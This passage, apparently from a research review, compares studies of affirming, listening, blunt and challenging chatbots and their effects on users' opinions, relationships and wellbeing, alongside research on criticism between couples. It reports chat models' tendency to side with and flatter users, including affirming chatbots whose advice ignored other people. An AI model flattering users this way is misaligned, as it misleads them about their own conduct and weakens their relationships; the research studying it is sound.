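The blunt chatbot, which simply contradicted people, moderated their opinions as much as the listening one did (d = 0.28 compared with the firefighter chat). *Designed to Agree*, a Tech and Social Cohesion newsletter article on the experiments, credits the listening chatbot with making views less extreme but leaves out that the blunt one worked equally well.

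The shift was small in either case. On a scale where 0 is the middle and 5 is the most extreme position, a d of 0.27 is roughly 0.3 points. Average extremity across all groups fell by 0.55 points in one experiment and 0.63 in the other, so the control group, who had only talked about firefighters, must have softened too. This is probably partly because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, and extreme answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer again. Opinions did not differ significantly between the groups in the first experiment alone, and the effect is clear only when the two experiments are combined.

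Wording mattered more for how participants felt about other people. The two comparisons in the table allow a rough estimate of the blunt chatbot's effect relative to the firefighter chat. Both groups gave their opponents similar ratings on words such as "selfish" and "intelligent". People who had argued with the blunt chatbot gave some ground on the issue, but their warmth towards opponents was about 0.3 lower (0.23 minus 0.55).

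It is less clear which part of the listening chatbot helped. Hruschka and Appel tested a receptive chatbot without active listening in the first experiment, but dropped it from the second to make the remaining comparisons more precise. It left people feeling better about their opponents than the blunt chatbot did (d = 0.33 on the descriptions and 0.55 on warmth), but not clearly better than talking about firefighters did. Receptive wording may therefore help mainly by avoiding the harm of bluntness, with the questions adding something more, but the experiments weren't designed to separate the two effects.

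### What changes opinions and what changes feelings

Rathje and colleagues drew a similar distinction using a different approach. They attribute the validating chatbot's effect on the extremity and certainty of users' views to its one-sided presentation of facts, and its effect on enjoyment to its validation. If they are right, developers could change which facts an AI presents and keep at least some of the warmth people enjoy.

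The disagreeable chatbot made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain, according to the paper's abstract. Particle.news, however, reports that disagreeable chatbots did not reduce extremity. The abstract is the more reliable source for the researchers' own findings, though both statements could be accurate if the result depended on the comparison group. Hruschka and Appel's pooled results also favour a modest reduction in extremity.

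These results show that wording can make a large difference, yet Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone did not alter the effect of affirmation. This is partly because tone and acknowledgement are different things. A chatty, affectionate reply can lack any understanding of why the user acted as they did, while a formal reply can show that understanding in one sentence. People also confuse the two. Research summarised in slides from Harvard Kennedy School found that people who are told to sound more receptive become polite and formal instead of engaging with the other view, although they learn the right cues easily once trained.

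The results also differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Cheng and colleagues' tone experiment asked people to judge a quarrel. Such judgements are much like opinions on the deficit, and Hruschka and Appel found that wording did not change opinions either. It did change how people felt about their opponents and whether they would talk to them. By analogy, acknowledging a user's point of view might do little to persuade them that they owe a friend an apology, but make them more willing to ring her. The tone experiment could not have detected this, because it varied friendliness rather than acknowledgement and asked about obligations rather than willingness to act.

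### Engaging, arguing back or leaving

Hruschka and Appel used software to score how receptive the language in participants' messages was, and found that people answered the listening chatbot more receptively than they answered the blunt one. In the second experiment, participants also replied to another person's opinion on a different topic after the chat, and the groups' replies were equally receptive.

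There is less evidence that bluntness makes people more entrenched in their views. Messages to the blunt chatbot were not clearly less receptive than messages about firefighters, and people's opinions still became more moderate. The cooler feelings towards opponents could reflect defensiveness that didn't show in the argument. But a scale of warmth towards strangers measures defensiveness only indirectly, and neither experiment counted how often people argued back or gave new reasons for their position.

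Participants in these experiments could not leave the chat early and still continue the study. Hruschka and Appel required at least six messages, and Cheng and colleagues' live chats ran for eight rounds. Outside an experiment, a user can close the window after the first unwelcome sentence or ask another chatbot. The measured effects of disagreement therefore include people who might otherwise have quit. If 40% of users quit at once and gained nothing, an average effect of 0.27 would shrink to about 0.16.

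Willingness to talk to the chatbot again is the closest available proxy for whether people leave. The chatbot's wording affected it more than any other outcome except ratings of listening (d = 1.35). A random person from the listening group would be more willing to return than one from the blunt group about 83% of the time. Particle.news reports that Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots also lowered people's enjoyment and their intention to use the chatbot again.

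People say they would welcome more disagreement. Tech and Social Cohesion reports a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrective information. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, because people can sincerely want correction in general and still dislike the correction they get, particularly when it is blunt.

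### Feeling that one has learned something

Users may say after an AI challenges them that the conversation taught them something. This is felt learning, which questionnaires can easily record. Measured learning requires a change that doesn't depend on users' own opinion of how much they learned, such as a corrected belief or a better reply in their next argument.

Hruschka and Appel found only a weak link between feeling open-minded and changing one's mind. They asked participants how open they were to information that might change their view, which is close to felt learning, and separately measured how far each person's opinion moved. Openness rose more than average with the listening chatbot and less than average with the blunt one, but opinions moved about equally with both. The correlation between openness and opinion change was 0.18, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation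 in the other.

The chatbots argued against whatever the participant believed, so a person whose opinion moved towards the middle had been persuaded, possibly by a poor argument. That isn't learning in the full sense. The closest these experiments came to testing a skill was the reply to another participant, which showed no benefit.

Interviews about personal relationships also rely on people's own accounts. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) describes people who used AI to help them communicate with partners, parents and others. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships, and the rest found it helpful. Several said that during conflicts with parents or partners, the AI's interpretations helped them see the situation differently. Those who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time, and some said they had learned enough from it to communicate well on their own, though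 a partner would be better placed to confirm that.

### From political opinions to personal quarrels

Some of the findings about political conversations probably also apply to personal ones. Users discussing a break-up are probably at least as sensitive to whether the AI has taken in what they said as users discussing energy policy. Blunt wording may well put users off more, especially from continuing the conversation, when the subject is their own conduct. The interviews suggest that people take up other interpretations of a private conflict when an AI offers them, though offering another interpretation is a much milder challenge than criticism.

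The effect on opinions is harder to generalize to personal quarrels. A chatbot arguing about the deficit can draw on public facts that the user may not know, but it has no such advantage in the user's own quarrel. This fits with the smaller effects that Cheng and colleagues found when the quarrels were real.

Improvement is easier to define in political experiments than in personal quarrels. Hruschka and Appel chose issues on which they considered less extreme views good for democratic cooperation, and they argue against moderating people's opposition to racist or sexist positions. Personal quarrels have no agreed midpoint. Someone whose friend borrowed money and lied about it may hold an "extreme" view of the friend that is correct, and a chatbot that moderated that view would not have helped them.

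The political experiments also differ from personal conflicts in who the other person is. Participants became warmer towards an unnamed person who would disagree with them about guns or Ukraine. Warming to a stranger is easier and less risky than forgiving a sister for something she said at dinner.

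## Relationships and wellbeing over weeks of use

Friendships and marriages improve or sour over months, although a single conversation can change what someone thinks of a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies on how affirming chatbots affect close relationships, and in the fourth they followed people through three weeks of conversations. People who used an affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used a neutral one, but their own wellbeing was no better or worse. Another group used a challenging chatbot, so this trial comes closer than the single-conversation experiments to testing whether an AI that disagrees improves people's lives. However, the researchers planned to compare every other group with the affirming one, so they did not make the most useful comparison, which is between the challenging and neutral chatbots.

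### Three chatbots from one model

All three chatbots ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with the same settings, so any difference between them came from how the researchers steered the model. One set of hidden instructions was enough to make the affirming chatbot, but the neutral one needed the two-pass method described earlier because chat models tend to side with the user even when not prompted to.

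To make the challenging chatbot, the researchers took the neutral chatbot's instructions and added a fake exchange, hidden from the participant, in which the user appeared to tell the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning. To check that the chatbots behaved as intended, they ran benchmark tests before the trial, had a language model grade a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants what their chatbot had been like.

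Suppose a user wants to drop a friend who "only rings when she needs something". A chatbot told to look for contradictions might answer, "You said earlier that she rang on your birthday. Does that fit?" That is much milder than the replies of Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot, which was instructed to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable. But the hidden request was only for flaws and contradictions, with no instruction to acknowledge the user's feelings first, so the trial provides little evidence about gentler challenges that combine criticism with emotional validation.

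### Why a friend might start to seem like hard work

The first three studies are about why someone might come to prefer the chatbot to a friend. In study 1, 228 people described a problem they wanted advice on and rated how important it would be to receive comfort, a boost to their self-esteem, information and a sense of certainty. Some rated this for a conversation with a person close to them, others for a conversation with a chatbot. People associated comfort and esteem with friends and family. In study 2, 391 people talked a problem through with the affirming or the neutral chatbot, and the affirming one provided both comfort and esteem straight away.

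In Study 3, 592 participants first named the person they would normally go to for advice. After talking to a chatbot, they rated how much effort it would take to make that person understand. Those who had talked to the affirming chatbot expected it to take more effort, regardless of how close they were to that person.

These are expectations, and the study ended before anyone spoke to the friend, who may have been easy to talk to. But expectations can matter a lot, because someone who thinks explaining a problem to their sister will be exhausting may not call her, and so won't learn whether it would have been.

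### Three weeks with a chatbot

Study 4 had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to the affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations, four a week, of 7 to 20 turns each. They chose their topics from 16 prompts about questionable decisions. Some prompts involved other people, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Others involved only the user, such as neglecting sleep, so some of the conversations had little to do with relationships.

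By the end, people in the affirming group were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to their chatbot as to close friends and family. Their satisfaction with their social interactions was also 0.19 points lower than the neutral group's (d = 0.20). They spent no less time with other people, so if affirmation does harm here, it does so by making that time less rewarding.

The researchers also measured intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. They detected no difference between people who had 12 conversations with a chatbot that picked holes in their reasoning and people who had 12 with one that told them they were right. This is a bit surprising, because one might expect the criticism to leave people humbler.

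The satisfaction result calls for some caution because it was exploratory. Satisfaction wasn't one of the main outcomes the researchers had committed to in advance, and the more outcomes a team examines, the likelier it is that one of them differs by chance. If the four groups were about equal in size, the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.05, which would hardly matter to anyone, to about 0.35.

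Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even a small effect adds up when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That seems right if the effect is real and ordinary users have such conversations as often as the participants did, but most probably don't. Four conversations a week about one's own questionable decisions is far more than the typical person has with a chatbot. But people who do talk to one that often may continue for years, and a three-week study can't show whether the effect would grow or level off.

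### Two explanations for the drop in satisfaction

Ibrahim and colleagues favour an explanation based on contrast, in which a chatbot that always seems to understand raises users' standards, and friends who need things explained twice start to fall short. Study 3 fits this explanation well, but their analysis of the chatbots' advice suggests another possible one. The affirming chatbot's advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice. Users who followed it might have had worse conversations that week, and so had good reason to report being less satisfied with them.

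If the advice causes the harm, a chatbot that raised the other person's side would solve much of the problem, however warm it was. But if the harm comes from the contrast between the chatbot and friends, a warm and attentive chatbot could make the user's friends look bad even while disagreeing with the user. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot, which people rated highly while it argued with them, might then do as much harm as a flattering one.

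Ibrahim and colleagues raise a similar worry, suggesting that an AI with a long memory of its user could make people feel understood without effort, whether or not it flatters them. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such memory in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group used a chatbot that carried over summaries of earlier conversations, another used a chatbot that had access to their answers to a long personal questionnaire, and a third used one that started afresh each day.

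Repeated use did more to change how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, than the information it had about them. Seeking advice from the AI could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people. Part of the drift towards AI may therefore come from using it regularly. That wouldn't explain the gap in satisfaction between Ibrahim and colleagues' affirming and neutral groups, who had the same number of conversations, but it suggests that some effects on users' other relationships would remain without the flattery.

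### Does challenge do better than neutrality?

Cheng and colleagues' experiments left open whether criticism has any effect beyond that of removing flattery. Comparing the neutral and challenging groups in study 4 would help answer this, but each planned contrast compares the affirming group with one of the other groups.

The missing comparison, between the neutral and challenging groups, can't be worked out from the others either. Average wellbeing in the affirming group did not differ significantly from that in either of the other groups, but neutral and challenging chatbots could still have different effects. Suppose the neutral group's wellbeing was really 0.08 standard deviations below the affirming group's, and the challenging group's was 0.08 above it. With around 340 people in each group, a trial would usually miss both gaps. The difference between neutral and challenging would be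 0.16 standard deviations, almost as large as the effect on social satisfaction.

The researchers have published their anonymised data and code, so another team could make the comparison. Because participants were randomly assigned to all the groups, it would be as fair as the planned comparisons, although results from an unplanned comparison deserve less confidence than those from one the researchers specified beforehand.

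The wellbeing result offers some reassurance to anyone who wants a more challenging AI but worries that constant criticism would wear people down. Participants spent three weeks discussing questionable decisions with a chatbot primed to find fault, and as far as the trial could detect, they felt no worse than those whose chatbot approved. However, they were paid volunteers, and someone who asks about a break-up at two in the morning may take the same treatment harder.

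### Compared with no AI at all

The group without a chatbot is a limited comparison. Its members completed only the first and last surveys, so they have no weekly ratings of social satisfaction to compare with the other groups'. They also had no task between the surveys, so any difference between them and the chatbot groups would combine the effect of the AI with the effect of sitting down 12 times to think about a personal dilemma, which might help or upset people even without AI.

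Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI websites and checked for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group was still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the break ended. Its members also saw more people in person. Their satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.14 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, just short of statistical significance, and their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

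The effects are small for a study of this size. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers designed the study to detect differences of 0.30, three times the initial drop in loneliness. Their main analysis departed from their registered plan, although the original method gave similar estimates. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably excluded the people who would miss it most.

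Few of these people used ChatGPT for comfort. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their past conversations, and 84.4% used it mostly for productivity. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. The loneliness in this study therefore seems to come more from the AI replacing conversations with other people than from anything it said. A chatbot that disagreed more would replace the same conversations if users consulted it just as often. It might still help by encouraging users to go back to a friend they had quarrelled with, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared use with abstention and didn't vary how the AI replied.

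### Which chatbot people choose

A challenging AI can help only the people who keep using it. Study 4 is weak evidence about who would keep using one, because participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 conversations. With this bonus, 84.3% of the people with chatbots finished, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly among the three chatbots.

The 500 participants in Study 5 described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of the three chatbots, which were labelled only as Models A, B and C. The researchers then asked which one they would most want to keep talking to. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The order in which people tried the chatbots did not affect the result.

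People who chose the affirming chatbot were much more likely than the rest to say that it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. So the majority wanted to feel understood and weren't mistaking flattery for good advice. Some of them might have chosen a chatbot that disagreed with them if it had also made them feel understood.

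These choices look inconsistent with the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, in which 77% of people wanted more correction and other viewpoints from AI. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that the same survey found AI conversations nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs, which gave respondents some reason to want this. If the survey and study 5 had used the same people, at least 31.6% of them would have both wanted more correction and picked the chatbot that affirmed them (77% plus 54.6% exceeds 100% by 31.6 points). But the survey sampled people from 70 countries and study 5 sampled people from the United States, so the true overlap could be larger or smaller.

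The questions differed too. People may want an AI to correct them about vaccines or history but not about their marriage. If so, the two results don't conflict, and the survey isn't evidence that people want criticism of their private lives. Those who want such criticism in principle but avoid it in practice might welcome a setting that they could choose while calm and that would still apply after their next argument.

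Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles will be enough, since people who can choose mostly choose affirmation. They put more hope in changing the models themselves. But if one developer makes its chatbot more challenging, users who dislike it can switch to another company's, and those who most need a second opinion may be among the first to leave.

Study 5 may exaggerate the problem, because people had only three turns with each chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that first impressions of an AI can fade. The study followed 2,028 British adults who had one conversation every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1, ranging from very cold to very warm, by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a pattern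 in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Here the trait was seeking a relationship with the user, through behaviour such as humour, personal disclosures and expressions of feeling.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired a little of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. People also felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warm versions. Feeling understood was what drew people to the affirming chatbot in study 5. Warmth isn't the same as agreement, so this is only a loose comparison, but it gives some reason to think that a challenging chatbot would look better after a month than after three turns.

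In the same trial, liking an AI less didn't always mean wanting it less. People given the warm versions reported more sadness when their conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, even as they came to like the AI less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the AI more while liking it less.

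### Why wellbeing hardly moves

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used the warm and cold versions of the AI did not differ after a month in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small effects. The groups also did not differ in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect wore off over the weeks.

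What people talked about made more difference than how warm the AI was. Kirk and colleagues had assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to discuss British politics. The first group ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than the second, by 0.06 standard deviations. Those who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than people in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once, so the personal conversations may simply have failed to help. (The researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random, which makes this second comparison weaker.)

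In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had most of their 2,302 British participants talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. Among people who discussed relationships, the figure was about 70%. Yet their wellbeing at that point was no better than the control group's.

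Some of these reports of following the chatbot's advice are doubtful. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, though they had only chatted about their hobbies. They may have taken up GPT-4o's tips about those hobbies, or people may readily say yes when a researcher asks. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore a better guide than the headline figure of three in four. The gap still suggests that some users would apologize if a chatbot recommended it.

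Luettgau and colleagues also found that the advice conversations briefly lowered wellbeing compared with the hobby chats. This is unsurprising, since thinking about one's marriage is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. If criticism from an AI causes a similar dip, users will rate the chat lower when it ends, whatever the later effects, and a developer who trains on those ratings will train the AI not to criticise.

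These null results have several possible explanations. General wellbeing depends on health, money, work and sleep as well as relationships, so even a chatbot that saved a friendship might not raise the score by much. Most participants weren't in a crisis and had limited room to improve. A few weeks may also be too short for effects to appear. When Zhao and colleagues surveyed people two weeks after their break from AI, the two-week group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, which had not been apparent when the break ended.

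An AI can affect measured wellbeing, though. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long randomised trial of Flourish, an app built to improve wellbeing. Loneliness fell in both groups, as it often does once a term is under way, but it fell more steeply among people with the app. Their positive feelings also improved, while the app seems to have done less for negative ones such as anxiety and anger. The trial compared a whole programme with a control condition, so it can't show whether disagreement played any part. Still, its results are a reason not to conclude from the other trials that AI doesn't affect wellbeing. Those trials support the narrower conclusion that an AI's warmth or agreeableness has not made a measurable difference to general wellbeing within about a month.

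### What users say about their own relationships

*From Content to Strategy* covers longer and more natural use than any of these trials. It draws on interviews in mid-2025 with 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships. Many said they turned to AI only when they had no other way to solve a problem with someone. They valued its patience, and some liked not owing anyone a favour afterwards.

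Several also went to AI because they felt their friends wouldn't challenge them. One woman said that female friends will "almost always take your side" and decide that the man is no good. Another sometimes wondered whether she had done something wrong and felt that only AI would give her an objective answer. This supports Meng's point that people flatter each other too. It also shows that at least some people who bring their quarrels to a chatbot want honest criticism.

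Users' own reports may not show whether they got honest criticism. Cheng and colleagues' participants thought an affirming chatbot was just as objective as a disapproving one, so a user who thinks she heard a neutral opinion may have heard her own. If she reports that the AI improved her relationship, she may mean that it made her feel better about her side of it.

Interviewees' memories are also weak evidence of the AI's effect. People who ask for help as a last resort do so when things are at their worst, and many quarrels then improve without help. An interviewee cannot know how the argument would have gone without the AI, and will naturally give some credit to whatever she tried last. The sample also leans towards people with something to report, since the researchers advertised for users who had already asked AI for this kind of advice. The half who noticed little effect could also be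 mistaken, because a change as small as the one in study 4, a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, would be almost impossible to notice in one's own life.

Randomised trials can account for quarrels that would have ended anyway, because this should happen at the same rate in every group. But they still measure relationships with other people through ratings from the person who used the chatbot. If that person becomes more satisfied, the couple may be getting on better, or the person may have started to win the arguments. Kirk and colleagues tried to get beyond questionnaires by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, which 44% did, but this measures attachment to the AI rather than relationships with other people.

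## What research on criticism between people suggests

No trial has yet followed people for months to see whether criticism from an AI helps them. Those who expect it to help usually reason from studies of criticism between people, which cover longer periods. Researchers have followed married couples for two years and problem drinkers for one. Their results give some support to honest criticism, though much depends on who gives it and how.

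### The argument from social friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary that *Science* published with Cheng and colleagues' experiments. She told Scientific American that taking advice from real people can cause "social friction", which feels bad but teaches us something. She argues that if AI flattery distorts that feedback, we know less about how to deal with others. Cheng, who has a similar worry, told Stanford that friction with other people can be productive but that AI makes it very easy to avoid.

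In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that a moderate amount of friction helps people learn and makes what they do feel meaningful, while too much overwhelms them. By friction they mean difficulty in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. Friends and partners create plenty of it, because they disagree with us, disappoint us and expect us to turn up when it's inconvenient. An AI companion agrees with nearly everything and asks for nothing, so people may drift towards it and lose the correction friends would have given them.

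Experiments support the idea that difficulty adds meaning. People find even pointless tasks more meaningful when the tasks are harder, and they ask as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished text by ChatGPT. But struggling with an essay is quite different from hearing from a friend that you behaved badly. Zohar and colleagues cite no study for their claim that friends' criticism helps us see our mistakes.

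They also treat loneliness as useful friction. Like hunger, it prompts people to act, for instance by ringing a friend they haven't seen for months, and an AI companion that soothes the feeling may remove the prompt. This assumes that AI does soothe loneliness. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, regular ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave AI up, which fits the worry about displaced friendships better than the worry about a silenced signal. (Few of those users had gone to ChatGPT for company, though.)

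Zohar and colleagues argue that AI removes not only tedious effort but also effort that people learn from. This is their answer to the objection that washing machines save effort too and nobody wants to go back to scrubbing, since a washing machine removes only the tedious kind. They make an exception for someone like an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, who may get comfort from an AI companion, and they think denying it to her would be cruel. They see a greater risk for an adolescent who is still learning how to make friends.

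Even if this is all correct, it shows only that people should keep some friction with each other. It supports making chatbots more critical only if criticism from a machine has the same effects as criticism from a friend. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. They point out that human norms of conversation developed among people who depended on each other and had to answer for what they said, whereas talk with an AI is largely free of consequences. They propose that habits from talking with AI may carry over into conversations with people, which they call "norm leakage". If so, a chatbot that criticised its users might get them used to hearing criticism, or to being able to switch off the critic.

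### Antagonistic AI

Two years before these essays, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) proposed in *Antagonistic AI* that AI systems should supply some of the friction. Antagonistic systems, as they define them, oppose, criticise or interrupt the user, or are even rude to them. The three kinds they distinguish are AI that competes against the user in a contest, AI that argues against the user's beliefs, and AI that attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. They suggest that such systems could help people reflect, become more resilient or improve their ideas.

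The researchers' evidence is mostly their own experience. One of them described a personal difficulty to an antagonistic chatbot, which asked, in effect, why they were thinking about it when they had better things to do. The researcher put the phone down and got on with something else. Standard GPT-4 had responded with stock sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept the researcher chatting but did nothing for the distress. In a worse trial, Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, told one of the researchers that quitting smoking was a stupid idea and that they probably weren't serious about it.

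The team also held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people, recruited through university mailing lists and personal contacts, invented antagonistic products. Participants were excited by the idea but uneasy about how people might misuse it. Cai and colleagues present the workshop as a source of ideas and say it can't show whether antagonism benefits anyone.

They do report one case in which an AI's harsh criticism seems to have been useful. They gave GPT-4 a draft of the paper and asked it to be as antagonistic as possible. Its criticisms were that they had thought too little about ethics and had no empirical evidence for the benefits they claimed. They were defensive at first, but then revised the paper. However, GPT-4 had the whole draft, and the researchers could check each criticism against it. Neither is possible when a chatbot criticises somebody's part in a quarrel.

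Cai and colleagues would allow antagonism only if users opt in after a thorough briefing and can stop at any time. They also want designers to check that users are in a fit state for it and to explain what the system is for, perhaps by giving the AI a role to play. Someone who asks for harsh challenges to their ideas has not agreed to attacks on their identity.

Resilience is one hoped-for benefit of antagonistic AI, which the researchers compare with exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear in a controlled setting until the fear fades. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, an article about learners who ask an AI for help instead of a teacher, however, argues that avoiding feared feedback brings these learners short-term relief but means they never find out that human criticism is bearable, so the fear persists. A critical AI might be good practice for a difficult talk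 with a friend, or another way of putting it off. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who practised with the AI then had the talk.

### Partners who try to change each other

Research on couples tests more directly whether criticism from someone close changes how people behave. In *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships*, Fletcher and colleagues (2009) filmed 61 couples trying to get each other to change, and classified what the partners said as positive or negative, and as direct or indirect.

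Suppose Ana wants Ben to stop using his phone at dinner. She could be positive and direct by saying, "I miss talking to you when you're on your phone. Could we leave both phones in the hall?" She could be negative and direct by saying, "You're being rude. Put it away." She could be positive but indirect by joking about the phone and telling him she knows work is busy, in the hope that he takes the hint. Or she could be negative and indirect by sighing that she must be very boring.

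Right after the discussion, the couples saw the direct approaches as relatively unsuccessful. But over the next 12 months, partners who had received direct requests or criticism reported changing more. Women who had been positive and direct also saw more change in their partners. The positive but indirect approach seemed to have gone well at the time but did not predict later change.

This is probably the best evidence from close relationships in favour of speaking plainly. It suggests that people's impressions just after a difficult conversation are a poor guide to its later effects. The results also favour gentle challenges over soft hints, since positive and direct speech was followed by change.

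But nobody told the couples which approach to use. People who speak plainly may have partners who are readier to listen, and that alone could explain the pattern. The study also mainly measured whether the targeted behaviour changed, which matters to a relationship but isn't the same as its quality.

Studies of relationship quality are less encouraging. *The roles of self-regulation and partner regulation on romantic relationship quality* covers 114 Australian couples. Their relationships were no better or worse when one partner made constructive efforts to change the other, while constructive efforts to change oneself went with better relationships for both people. Rousmaniere, a psychologist, summarises a study by Hira and Overall of 160 couples in which attempts to change a partner made neither person feel better. Working on oneself didn't consistently help either. The greatest benefit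 came when one partner saw the other making that effort.

Trying to change a partner may also hurt them. Overall and Fletcher (2010) surveyed 202 people about their partners' efforts to change them and followed 155 over six months. Those who felt more pressure to change were more likely to conclude that they fell short of what their partner wanted.

An AI has no wishes of its own about how the user should behave, so its criticism may hurt less than a spouse's. It can also turn the user's attention to their own conduct, which looks more promising in these studies than coaching them to change someone else. But if Hira and Overall are right, the user's insight will do little for the relationship until the other person notices a change in the user.

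Users may also take an AI's criticism less seriously. A spouse who complains knows the history and risks ruining the evening, so the complaint shows that the problem matters. Later research on couples found that blunt criticism tended to fail when it came from people with low self-esteem, perhaps because they were negative so often that their criticism no longer signaled a serious problem. A chatbot risks nothing by criticizing, and if it found fault in every conversation, users couldn't tell which faults were serious.

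### Looking at a quarrel from outside

People can also question their own view of a quarrel without anyone criticising them. *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel, Slotter and colleagues, 2013) followed 120 couples from the Chicago area, married for 11 years on average, for two years. Every four months, both spouses rated their satisfaction, love, intimacy, trust, passion and commitment. From the second survey on, they also described their most serious recent disagreement.

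In the second year, the researchers randomly assigned half the couples to do an extra seven-minute writing task three times. Each spouse imagined how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see the disagreement, and what good that person might find in it. They then wrote about what made this view hard to adopt during arguments, and how they could adopt it over the next four months. The researchers emailed them reminders between sessions.

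Marital quality declined in both groups during the first year. In the second year it continued to decline among the other couples but held steady among those who did the writing. The overall score averages the six ratings, each rescaled so that one unit is a standard deviation. It fell by about 0.06 every four months, and the writing offset about 0.05 of that. Over three such periods the difference adds up to:

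3 × 0.05 = 0.15

By the same calculation, the gap in satisfaction was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. That effect is small, but worthwhile for 21 minutes of writing. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between affirming and neutral chatbots, although they measured satisfaction with social interactions in general. The writing made a clear difference to every rating except commitment.

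Finkel and colleagues think the writing exercise worked by making people less angry and upset about their conflicts. Distress fell more in the writing group, and their analysis suggests this accounts for part of the benefit. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the benefit itself, because the link between falling distress and better marital quality was just short of statistical significance. The other couples also had no extra writing task, so some of the effect could come from spending more time thinking about the marriage.

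An AI could easily imitate this exercise. After someone describes a fight with their husband, it could ask, "How would a person who cares about you both see this?" The AI can ask this without endorsing what the user did or accusing them of anything. The question also suits an AI that has heard only one side, because the user, who knows far more about the marriage, supplies the neutral view. If the AI supplied that view itself, it would have to guess at the husband's side.

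Both spouses did the writing in the experiment, whereas usually only one person takes a quarrel to an AI. Finkel and colleagues did not test whether the exercise works when only one spouse does it. If one spouse learns to see both sides and the other doesn't, the first may end up giving way more often. It is also unclear whether neutrality is enough, because the imagined observer wanted the best for everyone, and that goodwill may have mattered more.

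In *Want less conflict in your relationship?*, Rodriguez (2025) describes a study that she and her colleagues based on a survey of 716 Americans living with a partner in May 2020. She reports that taking a neutral third party's perspective can defuse conflict and prevent later disputes. A survey is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people in calmer relationships may find that perspective easier to take.

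Even when both partners did the writing exercise, it stopped a decline in marital quality but didn't raise it. Stanford SPARQ, a centre that summarises psychological research, advises that the exercise suits relationships not already in serious trouble. A neutral view may come too late for the many interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* who turned to AI as a last resort.

### Confrontation in counselling

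Counsellors have long disagreed about whether to confront clients who play down their problems. *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) tested this with 42 problem drinkers. Some had an immediate check-up with a confrontational counsellor, who challenged them directly about their drinking. Others had one with a client-centred counsellor, who listened and tried to draw out the client's own concerns. The rest waited for theirs.

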